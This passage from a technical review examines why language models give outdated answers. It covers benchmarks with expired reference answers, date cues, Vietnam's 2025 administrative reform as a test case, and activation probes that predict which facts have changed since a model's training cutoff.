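| Gemma 3 4B | 12% | 37% | 51% | 53% | 19% |

When a model had written an outdated answer, it chose the current one from the list in 45% of cases for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the disease reports, averaged over the models. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the newer fact is in the weights but the models fail to recall it.

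That is probably true of many cases, but the percentages overstate how many. On a question with four options, guessing would pick the current answer a quarter of the time, and some options were easy to reject. GPT-4.1-mini's multiple-choice score on AWS fell from 63% to 48% when Nakshatri and colleagues looked only at facts where the new answer invalidated the old one and the old one was among the options. That was still 30 points above its free-answer score of 18% on the same facts.

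The rest of evolveQA includes facts where a new answer joins the old ones without replacing them. For example, Amazon's search service Kendra gained new ways to look up a user's access rights while the earlier ways still worked. If a model names only an earlier way, its answer is incomplete, but calling its belief stale would be misleading. By contrast, the number of regions where Kendra is available went from four to five to seven, so the old numbers are outdated.

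Vague questions also explain some of the failures. When Nakshatri and colleagues added the product, topic and exact detail to the prompt, scores rose by up to 11 points. If a model does better when the prompt specifies which storage limit is meant, part of its original error came from the wording. Adding only a date from before the cutoff changed the AWS scores by less than four points.

The controls seem to be harder than the changed facts, so comparing the two probably understates how much the changes reduce accuracy. GPT-5-mini's free answers matched either the current or an old version of a changed AWS fact 73% of the time, but it got only 55% of the controls right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 57% and 20%. The changed facts may concern better-known products, or a question with several stored answers may be easier to match.

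Nakshatri and colleagues also tested each fact with two yes-or-no questions, one naming the current value and one naming a wrong value, and gave credit only if the model got both right. The pairing matters because some models tend to answer yes regardless of the question. Gemma 3 4B answered yes to 81% of the control questions where yes was correct and to 63% of those where no was correct.

### When the reference answer expires

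A test's own answers can be outdated. SelfAware, a 2023 question set, lists China as the most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a model is marked wrong for answering "India" and right for answering "China".

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often this happens in five widely used tests. They first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. A search program then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and another language model compared these with the reference answers and with the replies of eight models. They calculated three measures over the time-sensitive questions:

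drift score = share whose reference answer differs from the current answer

misleading rate = share where the model's answer matches the current answer but not the reference

alignment gap = accuracy against current answers − accuracy against reference answers

The table shows the results, with GPT-4o mini as the example model. A peer reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper calculated the share of each whole test that had expired by multiplying the first two columns.

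| Test | Time-sensitive | Expired, of time-sensitive | Expired, of whole test | GPT-4o mini's misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% | 20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% | 17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% | 23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% | 22% |

On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini scored 37% against current answers and 24% against the reference answers, an alignment gap of 13 points. Models scored higher against the current answers in 70% of all pairings of a model and a test. The reviewer objected that most of each test is unaffected, and Jiang and colleagues replied that the damage occurs in the time-sensitive questions. The objection holds for overall scores, since expired answers barely change the overall TriviaQA score. But they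 can ruin a test of whether a model is up to date, because all of its questions are time-sensitive.

Some of the figures can't be correct, however. GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 78% of the time-sensitive BoolQ questions, including 17% where it didn't match the reference answer. On the other 61% it matched both, so the current and reference answers agreed. At most 39% of the reference answers can therefore have expired, not 64%, which lowers the expired share of the whole test to about 5% or less.

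Natural Questions has a similar problem. A current answer can conflict with the reference only if the reference has expired, which was the case for 24.2% of the questions. GPT-4o mini's misleading rate was 24.1%, which would require it to give the up-to-date answer to nearly every expired question while scoring only about 17% on the rest. More likely, the judge was inconsistent, for example by accepting a long answer as equivalent to the search result but not to the short reference. Jiang and colleagues also checked the retrieved answers and found about one in ten inaccurate. The results are good evidence that reference answers expire and that models then lose marks for up-to-date answers, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

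A passage supplied with the question can also go out of date. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, and GPT-4o mini's alignment gap went from +4 points without the passages to −15 with them. Jiang and colleagues mention a question about whether viewers have to pay for ITV Hub, a British streaming service. Its passage describes a subscription arrangement that has since changed. BoolQ began as a reading test, and following the passage is correct in a reading test. It becomes a fault only when someone uses the same questions to measure current knowledge.

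### Refreshing the answers without losing the comparison

Looking up new answers is cheap. Jiang and colleagues put the cost for the 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions at $49.53, nearly all of it search fees, and Nakshatri and colleagues spent about $400 to build evolveQA from scratch. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fully automates the updating, sorting facts into stable, evolved and newly appeared ones each time. Checking the results takes more work. Nakshatri and colleagues reviewed 100 of their items by hand and found that 80 met all their standards and about 92% of the reference answers were correct. An evaluator who refreshes a test every month without such a review may replace expired answers with wrong ones.

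Refreshing a test also makes scores harder to compare. Suppose a model scores 70% on the March version and its successor scores 65% on the September version. The successor may be worse, or the summer's changes may have received less coverage. Running the older model on the September version helps, although it will miss changes made after its cutoff. Unchanged controls kept in every version give a steadier comparison, as long as developers haven't trained on them.

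Storing the full dated record avoids some of this trouble. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, an evaluator with such a record only had to add an end date to Starmer's row and create a new row for Burnham. A question dated June 2026 kept its answer, "Starmer", so scores on it remained comparable, while an undated question needed a new reference answer from the day of the change. The evaluator can also rescore saved replies to the undated question if each reply is dated, because "Starmer" was correct in June and outdated in August.

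The evaluator still has to choose how current a model's answers should be. Nakshatri and colleagues use each model's own cutoff, so they scored Claude 3 Haiku on 717 questions against answers current as of August 2023, and Gemma 3 on 922 questions against answers current as of August 2024. This is a fair test of whether a model gives the latest facts it had a chance to learn. It doesn't show which of the two is more accurate today, since a model with an old cutoff can score well on answers that have all expired. Comparing their accuracy today requires asking both models the same questions and scoring them against today's answers.

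## When a model knows the new fact but gives the old one

Researchers have measured how often models default to the older answer by asking for the same facts with and without a date cue. Some have also intervened on a model's activations to check that the newer answer is in the weights.

### Early evidence from Llama 2

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) turned Wikipedia tables into 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked the questions without giving a date and compared the replies with the correct answers for every year. Llama 2's training data run to September 2022, yet its replies best matched the answers for 2019.

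They then tried to draw out newer answers, and scored each reply from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the reference answer. The largest Llama 2 scored 17.2 against the 2022 answers, and 27.4 when the prompt included five example questions with their 2022 answers and ended with "as of year 2022, the answer is". Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers worked about as well (27.9), although none of the training or test questions mentioned a date.

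Zhao and colleagues chose training questions that the model could already answer some of the time, to avoid teaching it new facts. The gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones. Fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't make the model more current, and fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an older test, shifted its answers towards 2017. When a question is undated, the year that the model's answer reflects is therefore partly a tendency that fine-tuning can change. But these scores are averages over thousands of questions, so they don't show which questions the model already had the newer answer to.

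### Parametric temporal conflict

Hossain and colleagues test one fact at a time. They turn the older-answer default into two inequalities and call a case that meets both a parametric temporal conflict. ("Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, another word for its weights.) With q for the undated question and c for the date cue, these are:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) > P(old | q, c)

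The formal definition requires a much higher probability in the second line, but the scoring uses the average log-probability per token and accepts any margin.

Both inequalities can hold even when a model has almost no information about who holds a post, because one of two very improbable names will still rank higher than the other. A knowledge-recovery filter is meant to remove these cases by keeping a record only if the new answer, with the date cue, has an average log-probability of at least −3, or a typical probability of about 5% per token.

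Suppose a model splits "Leo XIV" into three tokens and, given a date, assigns them log-probabilities of −1.5, −0.4 and −0.2. The average is −0.7, well above the threshold. The table adds two other invented facts:

| Fact | Undated: old | Undated: new | Dated: old | Dated: new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 | Conflict |
| Football coach | −4.5 | −5.0 | −5.2 | −4.8 | Removed by the filter |
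| Chief executive | −0.8 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −1.9 | Kept, no conflict |

The coach case satisfies both inequalities, but −4.8 corresponds to a probability of less than 1% per token. The chief executive case passes the filter but doesn't count as a conflict, because adding the date doesn't make the new name score higher than the old one. This is strange, since preferring the old name even when given a date is arguably the worse fault.

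The filter uses only one wording of the date cue, so it discards facts that a different wording would have brought out. It can also keep facts the model doesn't know. If a four-token name has log-probabilities of −8, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, the average is −2.25 and the record passes, although the model gives the first token a probability of only 0.03%. The model can finish the name once given the first token, but that is weak evidence that it knows who holds the post.

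### How often four models showed a conflict

Hossain and colleagues took 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They included a change only if the old holder had served at least 180 days and the new one started within 60 days of the old one's departure. The four models have downloadable weights and between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. All are base models, which haven't been fine-tuned into assistants.

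The filter kept 28% of the records for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 66% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the kept records, the conflict rate was 4.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, 8.5% for Mistral-7B and 10.3% for Llama. The rates depend on the threshold. Llama's rate rises to 13.9% when the threshold moves from −3 to −2, and falls to 8.7% when it moves to −4.

A short date prefix ("In 2013:") restored the newer name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. In the other 19 to 39%, the models gave the newer name with the dated wording used to define a conflict ("As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?"), which also changes "is" to "was", but not with the short prefix. Telling the models to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked in only 15 to 42% of cases.

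These rates don't measure the share of real answers that are needlessly outdated, for several reasons. For example, one of the records is France's change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. Neither is president now, but if a model ranks Sarkozy above Hollande when asked who the president is, it counts as having a conflict even if it would correctly answer "Macron".

Some conflicts may also be due to chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B preferred the newer name on 47.0% of all records without a date and 47.5% with one. Adding the date moved its preference to the newer name on 2.4% of records, so it must have moved it away from the newer name on about 1.9%. For Llama, these figures are 7.3% and 2.8%, which is better evidence of a real effect.

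The models' written answers were much less clear-cut than their rankings. When Hossain and colleagues let them write freely about the conflict cases, the date prefix produced the newer name only 1 to 15% of the time. Many replies named no one, such as one stating that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. Base models often answer this way, so the study is a better measure of which of two given names a model prefers than of what a user would read.

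### Changing the answer from inside the network

Activation patching tests how deep in the network the date takes effect. The researchers run the dated question and save the activations at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. They then run the undated question, replace its activations at the same place with the saved ones, and check which name the model gives the higher probability. They repeat this for every layer.

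Patching changed almost nothing in roughly the first 60% of the layers. At the best layer, it switched the preference to the newer name in 72 to 85% of conflicts, and a band of 6 to 14 neighbouring layers did nearly as well. But a network's next token is already almost determined at these late layers. Llama's best layer was its last, where patching comes close to copying over a finished answer. The result shows the depth by which the date has had its effect, but it is much weaker evidence about where the network stores a preference.

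The second intervention uses a single direction in activation space. For many conflicts about the same kind of post, Hossain and colleagues subtracted the activations for the undated question from those for the dated one and averaged the differences. They then added a multiple of this average to the activations for new undated questions. An average over many countries is unlikely to contain the name of one country's president, so if the correct new name becomes more likely, it presumably came from the model's weights.

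On subjects that hadn't contributed to the average, this edit restored the newer name in 32 to 54% of conflicts. It also changed 15 to 22% of the answers in control cases without a conflict. The main control was a random direction of the same length. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which each method restored the newer name, this time on all the conflict cases:

| Model | Date prefix | Patching, best layer | Averaged direction | Random direction |
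|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 72 | 52 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 85 | 62 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 | 82 | 29 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 82 | 38 | 31 |

The averaged direction clearly beat the random one in the two Qwen models, but only by five points in Mistral and seven in Llama. Adding the random direction switched up to 31% of the preferences, so many of them were probably slight. As another control, the researchers added the averaged direction at an early layer where patching had done almost nothing. It still worked in 41 to 46% of cases, so the edit doesn't show that the preference depends on any particular layer.

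For the conflict cases, all of this evidence suggests that the model has learned the new name but prefers the old one. The interventions are of little practical use, because the date prefix works better and does less damage, and the researchers' attempt to detect conflicts automatically failed.

### One reform and thousands of addresses

Phan and Nguyen looked for the same behaviour in the written answers of current assistants. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 by merging 52 of them into 23. On the same day, it abolished all 696 districts and replaced its 10,035 lowest-level units, which the paper calls wards, with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen's benchmark, ViAdminShift, has 7,995 Vietnamese questions about these changes, and the answers for before and after come from official tables.

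The design sorts places into four groups by whether their province changed and whether their ward changed. Places the reform left alone serve as controls, such as Mù Cả, which is still the same ward in Lai Châu province. Ngọc Long kept its name but moved from Hà Giang to Tuyên Quang. Lạc An, formerly in Bình Dương, became part of Thường Tân in Ho Chi Minh City, so both its ward and province changed. In the fourth group, only the ward changed.

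Seven small models that didn't know of the reform answered 73 to 91% of questions correctly where nothing had changed (the control group), and 0 to 1% where both the province and the ward had changed. In the second group, 88 to 95% of their answers would have been correct before the reform. The comparison is imperfect because each control question names the unit it asks about, so a model can do well by repeating that name. The control group also has only 43 wards.

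To find models that knew of the reform, Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province each of 80 wards belonged to, starting the question with "After the 2025 reorganization". Each ward's old province had merged into one with a different name. A model passed if at least half its answers gave the new province and didn't mention the old one. Twenty passed. Three other models' runs were invalid because too many replies were empty, so the true number may be higher. Of the 26 models the researchers ran on their own hardware, only Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

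They then asked the same kind of question without the opening words. Fourteen of the 20 models gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers, and the other six did so in 24 to 55%. Muse-Glimmer, whose standard prompt template adds today's date, had the highest rate. When the researchers removed that date, Muse-Glimmer gave the new province alone in 9% of answers and the old one alone in 89%.

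A single accuracy figure counts a complete explanation of the merger and an outdated address as the same mistake, although they would not mislead a user equally. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its undated answers, but 86% of those answers mentioned the new province, usually by naming the old one and then adding that it had changed. Among the 14 models, the share of answers that gave only the old province ranged from 14% to 100%.

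Starting the question with "As of" and a post-reform month brought six models to 100% but helped others much less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 45% and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20%, compared with 68% and 78% when the question mentioned the reorganization.

Mentioning the reorganization can also help a model guess the answer, because a model told of a merger can try a neighbouring province. With this cue, three models that had failed the knowledge test went from giving the new province in 0% of answers to between 19 and 43%. When the question included only a date, they gave it in 1 to 8%. The date is therefore the better test of what a model already knows, though it can also make a model overcorrect. With either cue, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly moved wards from unchanged provinces into neighbouring ones, and their accuracy on those controls fell by 18 to 21 points.

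Many of the questions included the old province in the address, so the models might have copied it. When Phan and Nguyen left out the old province, 19 of the 20 models still gave only the new province in at most 11% of undated answers.

The researchers wrote down the knowledge test, the accuracy measure and the main controls after a pilot with one model and before scoring the final test. They later added the count of answers that gave only the old province. The 80 wards come from 24 old provinces, and wards from the same province share an answer, so the test can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

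### From provinces to wards

A model that knows the main changes in a reform may not know the details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all named the successor of every one of 29 merged provinces without a date cue. But when the undated question was about a ward, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 rarely gave only the new province. The wording of the province questions may have helped, since asking which province the area of Bình Dương is in suggests that Bình Dương is no longer a province.

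The new ward names were even harder. Even when the question mentioned the reorganization, Opus 5.5 gave the right new ward 65% of the time, Fable 5.1 46% and GPT-6 40%. Four other models, including DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the right new province for 68 to 84% of wards but the right new ward for at most 4%. Empty replies lowered some of these scores, especially Fable's.

Phan and Nguyen describe the new province and the new ward as facts that the reform entails, but a model can't infer both equally well. If it knows that all of Bình Dương joined Ho Chi Minh City, it can work out the new province of every ward there, but it can't work out from the merger that Lạc An is now in Thường Tân. A model that gives the wrong province may therefore have failed to propagate the merger or defaulted to the older answer, while one that gives the wrong ward more likely never learned the new one.

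Knowing about the reform seemed to help models handle conflicting documents. Given one passage from before the reform and one from after, the seven small models gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for five models that knew about it. Adding dates to the passages improved the small models' results by at most four points. The five models also differed from the small ones in size or developer, so their knowledge may not explain the gap.

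### Where the date goes

Many products put today's date in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. To test whether that is enough, Phan and Nguyen put a date from after the reform in different places and asked about the 80 wards without naming their old province. They chose all these comparisons post hoc, after seeing the main results. They also varied whether a model could reason (write out intermediate steps) before answering.

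The table shows the percentage of answers that gave only the old province, so lower is better:

| Place of the date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 78–100 | 78–100 |
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100 for 10 of 12 models | 29–78 for four models |
| An earlier turn or a tool's output | 69–99 | 29 for GPT-6-Luna, the only model tested |
| "As of ..." in the question | 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10–86 for seven others | 0 for seven of eight models |

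The date's position in the prompt seems to matter more than its wording. Moving the sentence "Today is ..." from the system prompt to the question reduced outdated answers in six of eight models. An "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three models and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse.

Reasoning helped models use a date when the question gave one, but it didn't stop them from defaulting to the old fact when the question had no date. On undated questions that included the old address, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named only the new province in 9% of answers with reasoning, compared with 51% without it. Many of its longer answers named both provinces, with the old one first.

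Offering the models a tool that returns the current date had little effect. When not told to use it, five of the six models never called it, and the sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of questions but gave the old province every time. The result in the table comes from a run in which GPT-6-Luna could reason and was told to call the tool.

The system prompt has some effect on models' answers. With a plain system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old province in 6% of answers to the questions that included the old address. When the prompt included 1 January 2025 as today's date, the figure rose to at least 80%. A date that a provider adds to the prompt without showing it to users can therefore change the results of a product test.

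*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* describes a similar split. The researchers told models the current year in the system prompt, then compared the year each model named when asked with the year its grammar implied. To find the implied year, they had the model continue phrases such as "In 2019 there" and noted when it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". A small OLMo-2 model, fine-tuned with dated system prompts, named the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its grammar matched only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B named every year correctly and did best on grammar, with 53%. A model that repeats today's date correctly may therefore still complete text as if it were another year. Whether the same thing happens with the Vietnamese provinces is an open question, since nobody has tested both in one model.

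### Why the old answer comes first

All three groups that studied the default to the old fact suspect that the training data contain far more text with the old fact than the new one, but none counted the documents. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers replaced an invented fact's old answer with a new one in every training passage. The model then gave the new answer when it generated text, but accepted both answers when asked to verify them. On the real web, the old passages remain, and few documents state that the old fact no longer holds.

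The amount of text can't easily explain everything. Anthropic states the same cutoff for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, yet Sonnet gave only the new province in 51% of undated answers and Haiku in at most 11%. The two models may differ in size, training text and fine-tuning, and *Set the Clock* showed that fine-tuning alone can move the default by years.

Hossain and colleagues take the overlap in conflicts between models as a sign that recent training data matter. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models, which have the same architecture and training data, shared 38. But Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts in total. In both pairs, the overlap is about five times what chance would produce, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of recency.

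The other main explanation is that an undated question is ambiguous. Someone who asks about a ward in an abolished district may want to know where it used to be, and the old province is then a reasonable answer. To test this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names, without a district. With this wording, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93% of answers, so their earlier answers probably followed the wording of the question. For names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek still gave the old province 82% of the time and Haiku 5.5 gave it 49% of the time. Those questions are still somewhat ambiguous, because the name could refer to the old ward.

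Adding the Vietnamese for "currently" to the questions that don't name a province is a cleaner test. For Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, it worked as well as adding a date, and 92 to 100% of their answers put the new province first. A meaningless prefix of the same kind had little effect. This supports ambiguity as the explanation for these three models, though this comparison was also post hoc.

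Separating the explanations properly requires control over the training text. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, got this control by inventing 25,000 people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, then training models from scratch on 1,000 records per person. They gave some models each person's records in date order and gave others the records shuffled. They also varied whether all, half or none of the records included a year.

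The models trained in order did best on the period they had seen last and forgot earlier ones. A model trained on shuffled, dated records learned to answer dated questions about every period. Zhao and Zhu explain that when one person's old and new employers turn up close together in training, only the year tells them apart, so the model has to learn to use it. Both cases used the same facts and the same number of records, so training order may also influence the default answer.

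The same setup could test the other two explanations by varying the share of records that give the old employer instead of the new one. Each model would then answer the same question undated, with "currently", and with a date. If the amount of text is responsible, outdated answers should become more common as the share of old records grows, even when the question contains "currently". If ambiguity is responsible, adding "currently" should remove most outdated answers whatever the share.

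## Predicting outdated answers from a model's internal activations

The tests so far require an evaluator who already knows the current answer. Nobody can look up the answer to every question users ask a deployed assistant, so a warning signal from the model as it answers would be very useful. The obvious candidate is the model's confidence.

### Why confidence is a weak signal

Suppose a model whose training ended in January 2025 gives "Francis" a probability of 95% when asked who the pope is. Its weights don't change after training, so the same prompt produces the same probability on 20 April 2025, when the answer is right, and on 1 June, when it is wrong. Outdated answers about long-serving office holders can be among a model's most confident, because its training text about them is plentiful and consistent.

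Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is −Σ p log p over the tokens the model could write next. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token. Elbadry and colleagues tested it on a kind of outdated answer they call stale recall. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of these answers, and 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Since half of correct answers fall below that median, the model was somewhat less confident in the outdated answers, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, has a similar weakness, because it is low whenever a model repeats the same outdated answer, such as naming Francis as the current pope.

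A model's confidence is weakly related to whether its answer is the kind that changes. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.28 for changeable facts and 0.55 for fixed facts with a single answer. In the chat version, the averages were closer, at 0.79 and 0.88. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reran the test and again found lower accuracy on changeable facts. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 between models' uncertainty and human labels of which questions have changeable answers.

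### What the drift probe predicts

Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to predict change directly. They call a fact drifted if its answer changed between the model's cutoff and their copy of Wikidata from 27 April 2026:

drifted = (answer at the cutoff ≠ answer on 27 April 2026)

The label does not depend on the model's output. The same fact can have different labels for different models, because a change in early 2023, for example, came after Llama-2's cutoff of September 2022 but before Mistral's of September 2023.

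Under a slightly different rule in the paper's appendix, a question is drifted if the person who held the post in the year the question asks about took office after the cutoff. If a post changed hands in early 2024, a question about 2023 and one about 2025 would have different labels.

Combining the label with the model's answer gives five categories. The table illustrates them with the question of who coaches an invented team in 2026. A coached the team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. The last column gives real answers from Llama-2, with the correct answers in brackets.

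| Category | Cutoff | Answer | Drifted? | Llama-2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | 2024 | C | No | Bank of England governor, 2014: Carney (Carney) |
| Anachronism | 2024 | A or B | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (Sharp) |
| Stale recall | 2022 | A | Yes | Coach of PSG, 2026: Tuchel (Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | 2022 | B | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (Shapiro) |
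| Confabulation | 2022 | D, who never coached the team | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (Jelavić) |

Anachronisms, stale recalls and obsolete-current answers are all outdated answers, but the probe targets only those caused by a change after training. It should give anachronisms a low score because the facts they concern haven't changed since training. For example, if a model learned the new name but defaults to the old one, its answer is an anachronism, and a perfect drift probe would not flag it. Across all the years in the questions, five of the six models gave more anachronisms than the other two kinds combined.

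Most wrong answers on drifted facts weren't outdated. About 72% matched nobody in the record, though gaps in Wikidata and missed aliases probably account for some of these mismatches.

### Training and testing the probe

The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. Each question names a year in which the post had the same holder throughout. The researchers had six assistant models answer the questions and saved the activations at the first meaningful token of each answer. By this point the model has selected the start of a name, so the probe can use information from the answer as well as the question.

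For the activations h at one layer, the probe computes a probability of drift p, and training minimises a loss:

p = σ(w · h + b)

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for drifted questions and 0 for the rest. The first part of the loss penalises confident mistakes. The second pushes most of the coefficients w to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. The researchers trained on 80% of the facts, chose the layer and λ by cross-validation on those facts, and tested once on the other 20%. They kept all questions about one fact in the same group, because otherwise the probe could have learned during training that the governor of Pennsylvania had changed and repeated this in the test.

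The first AUROCs, 0.94 to 0.98, were inflated because the year in a question often reveals the label. For example, the answer to a question about 2012 can't be someone who took office after 2022. When Elbadry and colleagues kept only questions about years after each model's cutoff year, the scores fell by 0.09 on average, to between 0.80 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.93 for Mistral-7B. The year may still help predict the label, because a later year leaves more time for the answer to change. But it probably isn't the main signal, since removing the words about time from the prompts lowered the average AUROC of five models only from 0.92 to 0.88.

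To test whether the probe works on kinds of facts it was not trained on, the researchers expanded the dataset to 18 relations, including honours and media affiliations. When they trained the probe on all 18, its AUROC averaged over relations was 0.88. When they trained it on 17 and tested it on the one left out, the average was 0.82. A probe trained on only the original four relations reached 0.79 on the 14 new ones.

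Eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness had AUROCs that averaged 0.49 to 0.56. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the models were also wrong about most facts that hadn't drifted. Llama-2, for example, answered only 14% of those questions correctly over all years. A perfect detector of wrong answers would flag nearly all the drifted questions and 86% of the others, so its AUROC would be about 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.62 across the six models. The published comparison covers only later years, when this ceiling may be higher, but detecting errors and detecting change are clearly different tasks on this dataset.

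A second probe, trained only on outdated answers (stale recalls) and apparent inventions (confabulations), did distinguish between them, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 is very uncertain because that model gave only 18 stale recalls in total.

### What the near-perpendicular directions show

The coefficients of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained two more probes, for correctness and for uncertainty, and measured the angle between each one's direction and the drift probe's:

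cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 0 means the directions are perpendicular. This comparison used a different penalty in the loss, because two probes that keep no coefficients in common have a cosine of 0 whatever they measure. All 12 cosines were at most 0.09 in size, with a median of 0.025.

A low cosine between two probes' directions is weak evidence that they detect different properties. Llama-2's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Probes for the same property can also point in quite different directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports cosines mostly below 0.5 between probes that predict correctness on different question sets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports five mutually perpendicular directions that each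 separated true from false statements in every training domain.

The ordinary cosine also counts all dimensions equally, although activations hardly vary along most of them. A better comparison weights each dimension by the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary together:

weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports tests in which the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes explained at least 93% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's task. Ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 6%.

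When Σ is computed from the same data, the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores, which Elbadry and colleagues also measured. Drift scores had correlations of −0.12 to −0.02 with correctness scores and at most 0.20 in absolute value with uncertainty scores. These low correlations suggest that the probes measure different things, and they are much better evidence of this than the raw angles.

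In the projection tests, the researchers removed the part of each activation vector that lies along the correctness and uncertainty directions, then trained a new drift probe on what was left. The AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Removing ten successive correctness directions, or ten for uncertainty, changed it by at most 0.006. A linear probe can therefore detect drift without the directions that the correctness and uncertainty probes use. Drift detection could still depend on correctness or uncertainty, since either could also be present in directions that the procedure missed, or in a form that no linear probe can read.

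The tests also don't show that the model uses this information when it answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the average difference between activations for stale recalls and for correct answers, which changed none of 300 outputs from Llama-2. But the direction they removed has almost nothing in common with the drift probe's direction, so the result provides little evidence about the probe.

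### What could the probe be reading?

A network computes its activations from its weights and the prompt, and neither contains information about events after training. When Llama-2 names Wolf as governor in 2024, its activations can't reflect that Shapiro took office in January 2023. The probe is therefore, in effect, forecasting which answers will change, using features that were already in the model at the cutoff and tend to go with later change. It is trained on labels from 2026 to identify those features.

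Uncertain cutoffs may be an exception, because a change labeled as happening after training may be in the training text. To check, Elbadry and colleagues dropped every training fact whose label would differ if the cutoff were up to 12 months earlier or later. The AUROC over 18 relations fell from 0.88 to 0.84, so errors in the cutoff probably don't explain the result.

The most natural explanation is volatility, meaning that some posts change hands more often than others. The researchers tested it with a formula that needs no access to the model:

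risk = 1 − exp(−ρ × t)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years from the cutoff to the date in the question. For a club that replaces its coach every two years, the risk after three years is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%. For a company that changes owner every twenty years, it is 14%.

On the 92% of questions about facts that had changed before, this formula scored 0.71, well above the methods based on confidence or correctness, and the probe scored 0.91. The probe also did better within each relation (0.92 to 0.81 for head coaches), so it wasn't just separating coaches from owners. The formula can't rank facts with no recorded change, but the probe still scored 0.78 on them. Past turnover is therefore informative, but the probe uses more information than a simple count of changes.

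The drift probe could still be a better measure of volatility. Fierro and colleagues found that linear probes could distinguish changeable from fixed facts with 74 to 89% accuracy, even for relations the probes weren't trained on, and that the popularity of the subject didn't explain this. The wording of a question also helps predict whether its answer can change. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier that takes only the question as input, and it identified changeable answers with an F1 score of 0.91 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The drift probe has a harder task, because all the posts in its main dataset can change. Even so, a text classifier trained on the same drift labels would be a useful comparison, and Elbadry and colleagues' baselines don't include one.

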